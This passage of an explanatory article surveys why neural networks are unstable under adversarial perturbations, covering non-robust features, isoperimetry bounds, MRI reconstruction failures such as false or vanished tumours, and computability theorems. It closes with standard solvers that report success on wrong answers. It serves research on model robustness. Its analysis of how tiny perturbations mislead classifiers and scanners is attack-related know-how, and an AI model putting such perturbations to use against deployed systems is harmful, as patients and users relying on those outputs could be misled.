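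In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network trained to resist attacks. For each training photograph, they searched for a different image that produced nearly the same values in the network's last internal layer. Each search began from an unrelated photograph, so that patterns the robust network ignored would no longer match the label. A network trained in the ordinary way on these new images had good accuracy on both normal and attacked images. When they used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training method was the same, so the difference in stability came from the data.

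*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether these fragile features belong to the objects themselves or are artefacts. It suggests that people may miss them because our perception is less acute or because the patterns are spread across the whole image. Whether the features are real or artefacts makes little difference to a user, because a pattern that predicts the label on clean photographs but reverses under an invisible change is unreliable in both cases.

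This explanation is incomplete, because some adversarial examples are plain errors. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use any predictive features, so a network can't learn to classify real images from them.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the perturbed inputs in the invented task are not proper adversarial examples. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so even somebody who knew all the probabilities would change the label. By contrast, a photograph of a dog still plainly shows a dog after an attack.

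### Does accuracy require fragile features?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues tested whether real images force the same choice between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distances between classes in four image datasets and found them much larger than the perturbations attackers normally use.

With a gap like this, a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Suppose any two images from different classes differ by at least 0.2 in some pixel, and an attacker may change each pixel by less than 0.1. The perturbed image is then less than 0.1 away from its original and more than 0.1 away from every image of another class. A classifier that gives it the label of the nearest image in the dataset will always be right. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

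I think this rebuts the claim that accuracy must come at the cost of stability on these datasets, but it does little to weaken the second explanation. The nearest-image classifier already has the right label for every image. Given a new photograph, it would have to rely on the closest stored image, which is often a poor guide. Yang and colleagues say that their result does not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution of images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also finds that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters. A network can depend on fragile features even if it would be possible to do without them.

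### The geometry of many dimensions

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a cause in geometry alone. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), they studied a classification task in which each class of points lies on its own sphere, one inside the other, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. They proved that if a classifier gets even a small fixed share of a sphere wrong, a typical point on that sphere must lie very close to a misclassified point, and that this distance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

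This sounds odd because in two or three dimensions a small region is far from most points. In many dimensions it is not. Take inputs made of 10,000 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their Euclidean norm is typically about 100. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. A classical result, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives a minimum for how many inputs lie within a distance $t$ of an error:

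$$P(\text{an error lies within } t)\ \ge\ \Phi(t-2.33)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 2.33 is the value for an error rate of 1%. At least half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% are within 4.65, which is less than 5% of the typical norm. Making the classifier more accurate hardly helps, because even if it is wrong on only one input in a million, half of all inputs are still within 4.75 of an error.

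The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to neural networks, classical software and people. In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues derived similar limits for inputs in a cube, which is a closer match to images. Their limits hold provided that no class is too tightly concentrated.

But photographs are concentrated in a minute part of the space, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. The bound may therefore be too weak to matter. Ilyas and colleagues say that such theories often fail to capture what happens in practice. In their own experiment, the images in the two modified training sets had the same number of pixels. One set produced a fairly robust network and the other a fragile one, so the number of dimensions can't explain the difference.

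Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) adds the size of the network. If a network with $P$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ examples with $d$ inputs each, and fits them so closely that it reproduces some of the random noise in the labels, then its Lipschitz constant is at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. About 60,000 parameters can be enough to memorise that many labels, but the formula then gives $\sqrt{784}=28$. To bring it down to 1, the network would need 784 times as many parameters, about 47 million. A network can thus be big enough to get every training example right and still be far too small to do it smoothly.

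The law assumes, among other technical conditions, that the inputs spread out much as in the example above and that the weights are not astronomically large. It is also only a lower bound, so a large network may be smooth, but the law does not guarantee that training will produce a smooth one. This is consistent with the mixed results of larger models on corrupted images.

### Reconstruction from incomplete measurements

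Medical imaging has a further source of instability, because the measurements don't determine the picture. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) traces the problem to the kernel of the measurement process $A$, the set of all images that produce measurements of zero. Adding one of these images to a scan changes the picture but not the measurements. An MRI image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns. Recording a quarter of the frequencies gives 16,384 measurements, so the kernel has 49,152 dimensions.

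Instability follows from a few lines of algebra. Let $x$ be a healthy scan and $x'$ the same scan with a small tumour. Suppose a network $\Psi$ reconstructs both well, with an error of at most $\eta$ each:

$$\|\Psi(Ax)-x\|\le\eta,\qquad \|\Psi(Ax')-x'\|\le\eta$$

The two reconstructions must then be nearly as far apart as the two true images. They can be closer by $\eta$ at each end, but no more:

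$$\|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\|\ \ge\ \|x-x'\|-2\eta$$

Dividing by the distance between the measurements gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant $K$:

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{\|x-x'\|-2\eta}{\|Ax-Ax'\|}$$

Gottschling and colleagues constructed an example in which the tumour had a Euclidean norm of 0.4 but changed the measurements by only 0.005566, because its details lay mainly in frequencies that the scanner did not measure. If the network's errors are no larger than 0.005566, the bound is about $(0.4-0.011)/0.005566$, or 70, so an error in the measurements can grow seventyfold in the picture. Noise of size 0.005566 can make the healthy patient's data exactly match those of the patient with the tumour, and the network will then produce a picture with a tumour. Noise of the same size can also make a real tumour disappear from the picture.

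The bound falls as the network gets less accurate. It is about 36 with errors of 0.1, and zero with errors of 0.2, which is half the distance between the images. With errors that large, the network could be stable by returning the same picture, with half a tumour, in both cases, but that picture would be useless for the diagnosis.

Gottschling and colleagues trained a network on the two images, and small perturbations made it show a false tumour and miss a real one. They also ran a classical method on the data, and it didn't show the tumour even without a perturbation. It was stable partly because it left out a detail that the measurements hardly contained.

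The main limit of this explanation is that the bound holds for any reconstruction method, so it can't show that neural networks are less stable than other methods. The 2020 preprint of *The Troublesome Kernel* has a subtitle about why deep learning is "typically unstable", but the later version in *SIAM Review* presents its results as applying to arbitrary reconstruction methods. That fits the experiments in which classical methods were about as fragile as networks.

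The bound also requires two realistic images that differ greatly but have nearly the same measurements. If no such pair exists among the scans a hospital will take, a method can be both accurate and stable. Compressed sensing relies on guarantees that no such pair exists among images with a simple description. Training on real scans offers no similar guarantee, because a few thousand examples don't show which unseen details are possible.

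Such failures can occur without an attacker. Gottschling and colleagues proved that harmful perturbations fill regions around the worst one, so random noise has a nonzero probability of producing one, though that probability could be too small to matter. They also added random noise to a heart scan and had the Deep MRI network reconstruct it. They first used the noise pattern that caused the worst artefact out of 100, then the worst out of 20, and then a single pattern without selection. A false dark area appeared in all three cases. Because they tested only one network on one image, we can't estimate from this how often such failures happen.

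*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to false details and concludes that a method that is too stable will also hallucinate. If its output barely reacts to the measurements, it must give almost the same picture for two different patients, and some detail will be wrong for at least one of them. The paper also proves that if a method only returns realistic images that fit the measurements, its false details cannot exceed a certain size, which depends on the scanner and the set of possible images. It gives an algorithm for estimating the smallest false detail that any method would risk on a particular scan. Stability therefore cannot prevent hallucination when information is missing, and the only remedy is to measure more or to know more about the images beforehand.

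### A theorem about networks of a fixed size

*The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) offers the most ambitious explanation. Its Theorem 2.2 shows that networks of a size fixed in advance can be bound to fail even on tasks for which a stable and accurate network exists.

The order of the conditions matters. There are a constant $C$ and an infinite collection of yes-or-no classification problems on inputs of two or more numbers between 0 and 1. For every problem in the collection and every $\varepsilon>0$, however small, there are distributions of inputs with the following property. Choose any network architecture with hidden layers of $N_1,\dots,N_k$ neurons, any probability $p$ between 0 and 1, and any number of failures $q$. Draw $r$ training examples and $s$ validation examples at random, with

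$$r+s\ \ge\ C\,\max\Big\{p^{-3},\ q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_k+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\}$$

Then, with a probability above $1-p$, all of the following are true:

- Some network with the chosen architecture minimises the training loss and gets every training and validation example right.
- For every network with that architecture, regardless of how anyone trained it, a single perturbation smaller than $\varepsilon$ makes it fail at $q$ or more of the examples. The perturbation changes at most two of the input numbers.
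- A network of a different size gets every example right and stays right when the inputs change by up to a certain small amount.

The proof uses a misleading clue. Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, illustrate this with a person learning the foreign word for "fire truck" from photographs. Every picture of a fire truck also has a small blue line in the corner, so she may conclude that the word means "blue line". She would then pass any test in which the line is present and fail without it.

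In the theorem, the first input number determines the right answer: the range from 0 to 1 is divided into bands that alternate between yes and no and get narrower towards zero. The second number is the blue line. In the examples, it is 0 when the answer is no and a tiny value $\delta$ when the answer is yes. A network can get every example right by multiplying this number by $1/\delta$, but a change of size $\delta$ erases the clue, so the network has to use the first number instead. Along a line, a ReLU network has at most $(N_1+1)\cdots(N_k+1)$ straight pieces, and its answer can switch between yes and no only once on each piece. If the examples cross more bands than these switches allow, the network must get some of them wrong. A network with more neurons can follow all the bands without the clue.

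This is a case of the second explanation, with a fragile feature that predicts the answer perfectly. The theorem also shows that no training method can avoid the failure if the network is too small for the number of examples. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that there is no remedy within standard deep learning, since developers normally set the architecture before training. They also say that more training data can make the problem worse.

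The data condition makes the practical reach much smaller than that suggests. Consider a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, tiny by today's standards, and ask for just one guaranteed failure, so $q=1$. The condition requires at least

$$C\times(101\times101)^{3/2}=C\times 1{,}030{,}301$$

examples. Bastounis and colleagues don't give a value for $C$ in the theorem. If it is 1, we need about a million examples to be sure of a single failure.

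| Hidden layers of 100 neurons | Examples needed for one guaranteed failure |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 1 million × $C$ |
| 3 | about 1 billion × $C$ |
| 10 | about $10^{30}$ × $C$ |

Every further layer multiplies the requirement by about 1,000. Unless $C$ is extremely small, no dataset will ever meet the condition for a modern deep network, so the theorem won't apply to one. The guaranteed share of failures is also small and shrinks as the data grow, because guaranteeing a thousand failures takes over 31,000 times as many examples as guaranteeing one. The theorem alone doesn't show that the networks are unstable on most inputs, although Bastounis and colleagues call them "universally unstable".

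The stable network is hardly practical either. It is guaranteed to withstand perturbations only up to size $(Cn)^{-4}$, where $n$ is the larger of $r$ and $s$ divided by $p$. With a million examples split evenly, $p=½$ and $C=1$, this is $10^{-24}$. Ordinary computer arithmetic can't distinguish a pixel value of 0.5 from one that differs by this amount.

There is also no evidence that photographs or scans resemble the problems in the collection. The collection is infinite, but it could still leave out most problems. The instability of AlexNet or GoogLeNet needs an explanation that applies to their own data, and Ilyas and colleagues' experiments come closer to providing one.

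Still, the theorem shows that training can fail to find a stable and accurate network even when one exists and training achieves its objective perfectly. In these problems the developer could at least choose a larger network, but that leaves open whether an algorithm could always compute the right one.

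## Can an algorithm always find a stable network that exists?

By the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function there is a neural network that approximates it as closely as we like. So if the right answer changes only gradually with the input, a stable and accurate network exists. But the theorem gives no method for finding it. In his slides, Colbrook lists three things that can go wrong: no suitable network exists, one exists but no algorithm can train it, or training it takes too much data.

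A proof that something exists sometimes leads to an algorithm for finding it. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Suppose that for every equation in some collection, the standard axioms of mathematics are enough to prove either that it has a whole-number solution or that it has none. A computer can then go through all possible proofs until it reaches one that settles the equation. If there is a solution, the computer tries whole numbers until it finds one. This may take an extremely long time, but it always finishes, provided the axioms are sound. With neural networks, it can be possible to prove that a stable network exists even though no algorithm can find it.

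Alan Turing proved in 1936 that some precisely stated problems have no algorithm, and in 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich showed that no algorithm can solve all polynomial equations in whole numbers. The mathematician Stephen Smale later listed 18 problems for the 21st century, the last of which was "What are the limits of intelligence, both artificial and human?" Thesing and colleagues point out that this question echoes Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. The Cambridge and Oslo theorem is a narrow contribution to this problem, because it only concerns what an algorithm can compute from data of limited precision.

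### Inputs known to only so many digits

Computers can't store most numbers exactly. Even 1/3 has no finite binary form, and the matrix that describes an MRI scanner contains many irrational sines and cosines. Smale therefore called for models "which process approximate inputs and which permit round-off computations".

In the model behind the theorems, the algorithm never sees the true input $\iota$. It can choose any whole number $k$ and receive an approximation $\iota_k$ with

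$$\|\iota_k-\iota\|\le 2^{-k}$$

so $k=10$ gives an error of at most about a thousandth and $k=20$ about a millionth. The algorithm can ask as often as it likes, but it has to stop after finitely many requests, and its answer has to be right whichever valid approximations it happens to receive. This is more generous than real life, where measurements have a fixed precision and computers run out of time and memory.

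### A solution that jumps

A linear program is the task of minimising a weighted sum under linear conditions. Here is a small one:

$$\text{minimise } x_1+x_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_1+(1-\delta)x_2=1,\quad x_1,x_2\ge 0$$

The condition gives $x_1=1-(1-\delta)x_2$, so the sum to minimise is

$$x_1+x_2=1+\delta x_2$$

If $\delta$ is positive, $x_2$ should be as small as possible, and the solution is $(1,0)$. If $\delta$ is negative, $x_2$ should be as large as possible, and the solution is $(0,\tfrac{1}{1-\delta})$, which for $\delta=-0.001$ is about $(0,\,0.999)$. The solution jumps a distance of about 1.41 when $\delta$ changes sign. At $\delta=0$, every point on the line segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ is a solution.

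Now suppose that $\delta$ is 0 and that every approximation is also 0. The algorithm must eventually stop and give an answer. But it could have received the same approximations, and would then have given the same answer, if $\delta$ had been a tiny positive or negative number. The midpoint $(½,½)$ is about 0.71 away from both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and any other answer is farther from at least one of them. So no algorithm can guarantee an error clearly below 0.71, however many digits it reads. Choosing one of the two ends at random would work half the time, and the same ½ appears in the theorems below.

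If we know that $\delta$ is not zero, the algorithm can keep reading digits until the sign is clear. It will always finish, but we can't know in advance how many digits it will need.

The solution jumps at $\delta=0$, but the minimum value doesn't. It is 1 for positive $\delta$ and $1/(1-\delta)$ for negative $\delta$, and the two meet at $\delta=0$, so the value is easy to compute. For $\delta=-0.001$, the point $(1,0)$ gives a value within 0.001 of the minimum but lies 1.41 away from the solution. A company choosing between two suppliers wouldn't care, since both cost practically the same. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the brightness of two spots in a scan, choosing the wrong point puts the bright spot in the wrong place.

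Lee, Boche and Kutyniok (2023) generalised this in *Computability of Optimizers*. If the solution of an optimisation problem jumps by a distance $\kappa$, then under some technical conditions no algorithm can guarantee an error below $\kappa/2$. This holds even for methods that are certain to converge to the solution, because there is no computable rule for deciding when they are close enough to stop.

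*The extended Smale's 9th problem* shows that, for some classes of linear programs, no algorithm given approximate inputs can guarantee even one correct digit of the solution. This is compatible with Leonid Khachiyan's proof that computers can solve linear programs efficiently, because the time limit in such results depends on the number of digits in the input, and an irrational number has infinitely many.

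### Stuck one digit short

Colbrook and colleagues proved a similar result for networks that do sparse recovery, the mathematics behind compressed sensing. One version looks for the image $x$ that minimises

$$\lambda\|x\|_1+\|Ax-y\|_2$$

where $A$ is the scanner's matrix, $y$ holds the measurements and $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $x$. The second term makes the image fit the measurements. The first drives most entries to zero, which keeps the description simple, and the number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The task is to compute a network that takes $y$ and returns a minimiser.

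The training algorithm receives $A$ and a finite list of sample measurements to any precision it requests. It also receives solutions, but only to the approximated problem. These would not help in the linear program, because an approximation with $\delta$ slightly above 0 comes with the solution $(1,0)$ and one with $\delta$ slightly below 0 comes with nearly $(0,1)$.

A network that is right on every sample always exists. How closely an algorithm can approach it is another matter. Here, $K$ digits of accuracy means a Euclidean error of at most $10^{-K}$. For any whole number $K$ above 2 and any positive whole number $L$, there is an infinite class of problems for which all of the following are true:

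- **$K$ digits:** No algorithm achieves this on the whole class. For every algorithm, there is a problem on which its network misses this accuracy for every sample. Randomised algorithms can't guarantee it with a probability above ½ either.
- **$K-1$ digits:** Some algorithm achieves this on the whole class, but there is no limit to the amount of data that it, or any other algorithm, may need.
- **$K-2$ digits:** Some algorithm achieves this with only $L$ pieces of data.

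With $K=6$, for example, an algorithm can achieve an error of 0.0001 with a fixed amount of data. An error of 0.00001 may require an arbitrarily large amount, and no algorithm can achieve an error of 0.000001.

Each problem has a finite list of samples, and every approximation of a sample counts here as a separate piece of data. So an algorithm that needs more data needs more digits of the same measurements, not more patients. This is the same situation as in the linear program when we know that $\delta$ isn't zero.

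Faster computers wouldn't help. Colbrook and colleagues point out that the barrier remains even for a machine that could solve Turing's halting problem, which no real computer can do in general. The problems in the class are also well-conditioned, which normally means small errors in the data do little harm. But a problem can score well on the usual measures and still have a jump. In the linear program, $A$ is the single row $(1,\,1-\delta)$, so $AA^{\mathsf T}$ is a single number and its condition number is 1, the best possible value.

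The theorem is about accuracy. It doesn't establish how strongly the existing network reacts to perturbations, or that the networks an algorithm can compute are unstable. So even where it applies, it can't by itself explain the distorted scans described earlier.

Colbrook and colleagues also ran a small numerical test with a matrix of 19 rows and 20 columns and 8,000 training samples. Each correct solution had 6 nonzero entries out of 20. They compared LISTA, an established network design, with their own FIRENETs. In both, the layers imitate the steps of an optimisation method.

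| Class of problems | Error needed for $K$ digits | LISTA's error | FIRENET's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $K=1$ | 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.260 |
| $K=3$ | 0.001 | 0.00300 | 0.00260 |
| $K=6$ | 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 |

Both networks reached $K-1$ digits and missed $K$ digits in all three classes. Making the data about a million times more precise, from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-30}$, hardly changed the errors. These results agree with the theorem but add little support to it, since two networks can't show that every algorithm fails, and the problems came from classes built to cause failure. The table does show that the size of the error depends heavily on the class. An error of 0.3 could matter to a radiologist, while one of three millionths would not.

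### When an algorithm does exist

The second half of the same paper gives a condition under which an algorithm can compute a stable and accurate network. As we saw with the tumour example, reconstruction is unstable if two realistic images differ greatly but have nearly the same measurements. The condition, called the robust null space property, rules this out for images with a sparse description. For any two such images $x$ and $x'$, it ensures that

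$$\|x-x'\|_2\le C\,\|Ax-Ax'\|_2$$

with a fixed constant $C$. The measurements of two different images then always differ noticeably. The condition also repairs what went wrong in the linear program, because an image whose objective value is close to the minimum must now be close to the true image, apart from an error set by the noise and by how far the image is from sparse.

Under this condition, Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that builds FIRENETs, short for "fast iterative restarted networks". A FIRENET $\phi_n$, whose number of layers is proportional to $n$, satisfies

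$$\|\phi_n(y)-x\|_2\ \lesssim\ \tau+e^{-n}$$

where $\tau$ covers both the measurement noise and the distance from $x$ to the nearest sparse image, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The second term shrinks exponentially with depth. It is about 0.0009 for $n=7$ and below a millionth for $n=14$. Because the noise enters only through $\tau$, a small perturbation of the measurements can only do a correspondingly small amount of damage.

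The condition is realistic for MRI. Most natural images are nearly sparse when described by wavelets, which are small wave patterns of different sizes and positions. Colbrook and colleagues proved that the condition very probably holds if a scanner measures enough frequencies, chosen at random according to a certain plan.

They also tested a FIRENET on the same brain image and scanner matrix they had used for AUTOMAP, whose output had been severely distorted by tiny perturbations. They searched much harder for a harmful perturbation than they had with AUTOMAP, but the FIRENET's error stayed at most about as large as the perturbation. Adding 25 FIRENET layers to the end of AUTOMAP made the combined network stable too. The developers ran these tests on their own method, but the theorem also covers attacks they didn't try.

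In exchange, the error bound of a FIRENET never falls below about $\tau$, however deep the network is. Any detail without a sparse description adds to $\tau$ and may disappear. A FIRENET also cannot recover a tumour that lies almost entirely in frequencies the scanner skipped, because then the condition fails or $C$ is huge.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to make a network both stable and accurate. Colbrook and colleagues trained one standard network on clean measurements of ellipses and another on noisy ones, then tested them on an image to which they had added the words "Can u see it?". The network trained on clean measurements could reproduce the words but was unstable, while the one trained on noisy measurements was stable but washed the words out. The FIRENET was stable and kept the words, though its developers say such networks are "by no means the end of the story".

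The algorithm behind the theorem computes a FIRENET's weights from the scanner's matrix and the assumed sparsity, without using training images. A FIRENET is therefore closer to compressed sensing written as a network than to a trained network like AUTOMAP, and its stability is weak evidence of what ordinary training can achieve.

### Finding the best network of a given size

Ordinary training has a simpler goal, which is to lower the loss of a network whose size the developer has already fixed. Bastounis and colleagues show in their Theorem 3.4 that even this can be impossible. They fix an architecture with hidden layers of $N_1,\dots,N_k$ neurons and a number of training examples

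$$r\ \ge\ 3\,(N_1+1)\cdots(N_k+1)$$

For certain classification problems and any randomised algorithm, there are training sets for which a network that minimises the loss exists, but the algorithm gets the network's outputs wrong with a probability as close to ½ as we like, or higher. So no algorithm can guarantee a success rate above ½ on all of them. This holds even though the algorithm only has to compute what a minimising network would output on the training examples, not find its weights. When the algorithm fails, its error is at least about ¼, on a scale where the two classes are 0 and 1.

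The proof uses the same misleading clue as Theorem 2.2, the paper's result on unavoidable instability. If the clue has a tiny size $\delta>0$, a network of the chosen size can use it to get every example right. If $\delta=0$, there is no clue, and every network of that size is off by at least ½ on some example. An algorithm that reads finitely many digits can't always tell the two cases apart, and an answer halfway between them is still ¼ off. The failure isn't caused by training getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

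A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs $3\times101\times101=30{,}603$ examples for the theorem to apply. That is a realistic number, unlike the million or more (times an unknown constant) in Theorem 2.2. A network with ten such layers needs about $3\times10^{20}$ examples, so this theorem doesn't cover modern deep networks either.

It also sets an odd target, because an algorithm can miss it while labelling every example correctly. A program that does so agrees with the best network whenever a network of the chosen size can fit the examples. The program can fail only when the network is too small, and then only because it doesn't reproduce the network's mistakes, which wouldn't matter to a user who wants correct labels.

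### How much do the theorems rule out?

All these results are worst-case and concern specially constructed classes of problems, so we can't use them to estimate how often an algorithm would fail in practice. In the linear program, if $\delta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and the algorithm reads it with $k=30$, the probability that its sign remains unclear is at most $2^{-29}$, or about two in a billion.

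*The extended Smale's 9th problem* argues that such failures are not rare, and reports that standard software fails on basic problems drawn from standard probability distributions. But such software usually works with a fixed number of digits and stops at a preset tolerance, so it can also fail on problems that an algorithm would solve if it could use as many digits as it needed.

The barrier also concerns exact minimisers, which users rarely need. A doctor wants a faithful image, and the minimiser is only a means of getting one. The same preprint studies a version of sparse recovery in which the image may miss the measurements by up to $\tau$. Under a condition like the one for FIRENETs, efficient algorithms can find the minimiser to within any error above a certain threshold but not below it, and the threshold lies between $\tau/2$ and a constant times $\tau$. Measurement noise already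 limits the reconstruction to an error of about that size, so a more accurate minimiser would add little information about the patient. The computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, even relies on problems of a non-computable type, namely linear programs with inexact inputs.

The theorem is also a doubtful explanation for instability in scans, because an algorithm computed a stable FIRENET for the same scanner matrix that AUTOMAP used. Non-computability therefore can't be why AUTOMAP was unstable there. A more likely cause is its training, or an attempt to recover more detail than the measurements contained.

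### What changes when the data are exact?

The barrier depends on how the algorithm receives its input. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) confirmed it for Turing machines, the standard model of a digital computer, in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware*. But they report that it disappears for an idealised machine that can read and process real numbers exactly. In the linear program, such a machine would read the sign of $\delta$ and pick the correct end. No digital computer can do this with arbitrary real numbers.

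A digital computer can do it when the numbers come from a fixed grid, such as whole thousandths. Replacing real numbers with such values is called quantisation. In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) showed that classifying real-valued inputs is typically non-computable, because the label jumps at the boundary between two classes, just as the solution of the linear program jumps at $\delta=0$. They also proved that for quantised data the barriers to classification and training vanish or become easier to overcome.

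They warn, however, that quantisation is itself non-computable, so no algorithm can always tell which grid value represents the original number. If we round to thousandths and the true value is 0.0005, we may be unable to tell from any finite number of digits whether to round up or down. With $\delta=0.0004$, the computer would store 0 and then accept any point between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, although only $(1,0)$ solves the original problem. Quantisation lets a computer solve the stored problem exactly, but it doesn't ensure that the stored problem has the same solution as the original.

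How much this matters depends on whether the stored problem approximates a "real" one. In a scanner it does, because the measurements stand for physical quantities. But an image classifier has to label the file it receives, and the file is exact. A greyscale photograph with 10,000 pixels and 256 brightness levels is one of about $10^{24{,}082}$ possible files. With weights stored to 16 bits, there are also only finitely many networks of any given size. An algorithm could in principle test every network on every allowed perturbation of every labelled photograph, and return one that passes, if there is one. So the problem is computable for image classifiers, but this search would take far too long to run.

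The same is true of language models, which read text as a sequence of whole numbers. None of these theorems is about predicting the next word. The closest parallel is the near tie between "Queens" and "New York City", where rounding determined the answer much as the sign of a tiny $\delta$ does in the linear program.

For both kinds of system, proving that a stable network exists is still no reason to expect training to find one. A guarantee requires a further assumption about the data, as FIRENETs require sparsity and a suitable scanner. Nobody has a comparably precise description of the set of all dog photographs, or of all sensible questions.

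## Why can checking an answer be harder than producing it?

Most people expect checking an answer to be easier than finding it, and it often is when the answer comes with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a checker can test in a limited number of exact steps. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but a computer can then check a formal version of it line by line.

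Many answers have no such certificate. If somebody offers a route through 50 cities, we can easily check that it visits all of them, but nobody knows a short way to confirm, for every map, that no other route is shorter.

The small linear program from the previous section has a certificate if its data are exact. The task was to minimise $x_1+x_2$ subject to $x_1+(1-\delta)x_2=1$, with neither number negative. The constraint makes the sum equal to $1+\delta x_2$. If $\delta$ is positive, the sum can't fall below 1, and the point $(1,0)$ reaches 1. The sign of $\delta$ therefore certifies the answer, but a checker that has only an approximate value of $\delta$ may be unable to determine its sign.

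### Solvers that report success when they are wrong

In *The extended Smale's 9th problem*, Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić gave this program to MATLAB, a standard mathematical software package. Its linprog command offers three algorithms, each of which returns a solution and an exit flag. A flag of 1 means the algorithm has converged to a solution, and any other value indicates some kind of failure. The correct answer was $(1,0)$ every time.

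| $\delta$ | Error, "dual-simplex" (the default) | Error, "interior-point" | Error, "interior-point-legacy" | Exit flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{-1}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.000000000006 | 1 for all three |
| $2^{-24}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.00000007 | 1 for all three |
| $2^{-26}$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 1 for all three |
| $2^{-28}$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.46 | 1 for all three |
| $2^{-30}$ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.71 | 1 for all three |

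Two of the algorithms had an error of 1.4, which is the distance between the two possible solutions, so they returned the wrong one. The third moved towards the midpoint, which is 0.71 away from the right answer, and none of the three reported a problem.

MATLAB's lasso command, which solves a relative of the sparse-recovery problem, did only slightly better. It has no exit flag but can issue a warning. Across three settings and eight values of $\delta$, it returned 15 badly wrong answers and issued warnings for 4 of them. With the strictest tolerance and a practically unlimited number of steps, it solved one case correctly in 23 minutes and gave no answer within 12 hours in three others. For the two smallest values of $\delta$, it returned a wrong answer without a warning in under a hundredth of a second.

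A more careful checker could have avoided these failures, because MATLAB's numbers are precise enough to distinguish $1-2^{-30}$ from 1, so the data included the sign of $\delta$. The likely cause is the solver's tolerance. For $\delta=2^{-26}$, the wrong solution has a sum only about 15 billionths above the minimum, which a solver would normally treat as no difference. In that case, the flag correctly indicates that the sum is within tolerance of the minimum, but it misleads users into thinking the solution is right.

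The preprint also reports an experiment on random problems with one measurement and many unknowns. When the coefficients were spread evenly over an interval, the well-known solver spgl1 succeeded less often as the number of unknowns grew, and the preprint states without a full proof that its success rate tends to zero. In such a problem, the solution puts all its weight on the unknown with the largest coefficient. The more coefficients there are, the closer the two largest tend to be, so near ties become common by chance.

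### A correct solution may not help the checker

Better software could have caught the errors in the table, but Theorem 5.1 of the same preprint concerns errors that no software can catch reliably. A solver's exit flag is defined as 1 if its answer has $K$ correct digits and 0 if it doesn't. For certain classes of linear programs and sparse-recovery problems, no algorithm can compute this flag for every input, and no randomised algorithm can guarantee getting it right with probability above ½. This remains true even if the checker has an oracle, an imaginary helper that supplies a solution correct to within a tiny error.

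It seems that a checker with a correct solution would only have to compare it with the solver's answer. The linear program shows why this can fail. Suppose the solver returns $(0,1)$, the oracle supplies $(1,0)$, and all the digits of $\delta$ read so far are zero. Two situations fit these facts:

- $\delta$ is exactly 0. Every point between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ is then a solution, so the solver is right and the flag should be 1.
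- $\delta$ is positive but too small to show up yet. Only $(1,0)$ is a solution, so the solver is wrong and the flag should be 0.

The checker has the same information in both situations and must give the same verdict, so it will be wrong in one of them. If it reads more digits, the same problem recurs with a smaller $\delta$. The oracle doesn't help because it supplies one solution, while the checker has to determine whether the solver's answer is another solution.

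If a problem has only one solution, comparing the two answers normally shows whether the computed one is correct. The theorem also gives classes of linear programs for which the exit flag can be computed only with an oracle.

It calls checking "strictly harder" than solving because we could solve the problem if we were given the exit flag, but, as we have just seen, a correct solution doesn't give us the flag. In the linear program with a tiny or zero $\delta$, if the flag is 1, we can keep the solver's answer. If the flag is 0, $\delta$ isn't zero, so we can read its digits until its sign is clear. "Harder" here refers to what an algorithm can do at all, not how long it takes.

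The theorem assumes that the solver only returns plausible answers, meaning answers close to the solution of some problem in the class. Without this condition, a solver could return an absurd value whenever it failed, and its failures would be trivial to detect. The theorem also depends on inexact data and on problems that can have several solutions far apart. Checking a factorisation involves neither difficulty, since the numbers are exact and the checker can multiply the proposed factors.

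Certification is sometimes possible even with inexact data. The proof of Kepler's conjecture succeeded even though it relied on more than 50,000 checks of the non-computable type mentioned earlier. According to the preprint, the quantity in question stayed strictly below its limit in every check. A computer needs only a few digits to confirm that 4.999 is less than 5, but if the quantity were exactly 5, no finite number of digits would confirm that it is at most 5.

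### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

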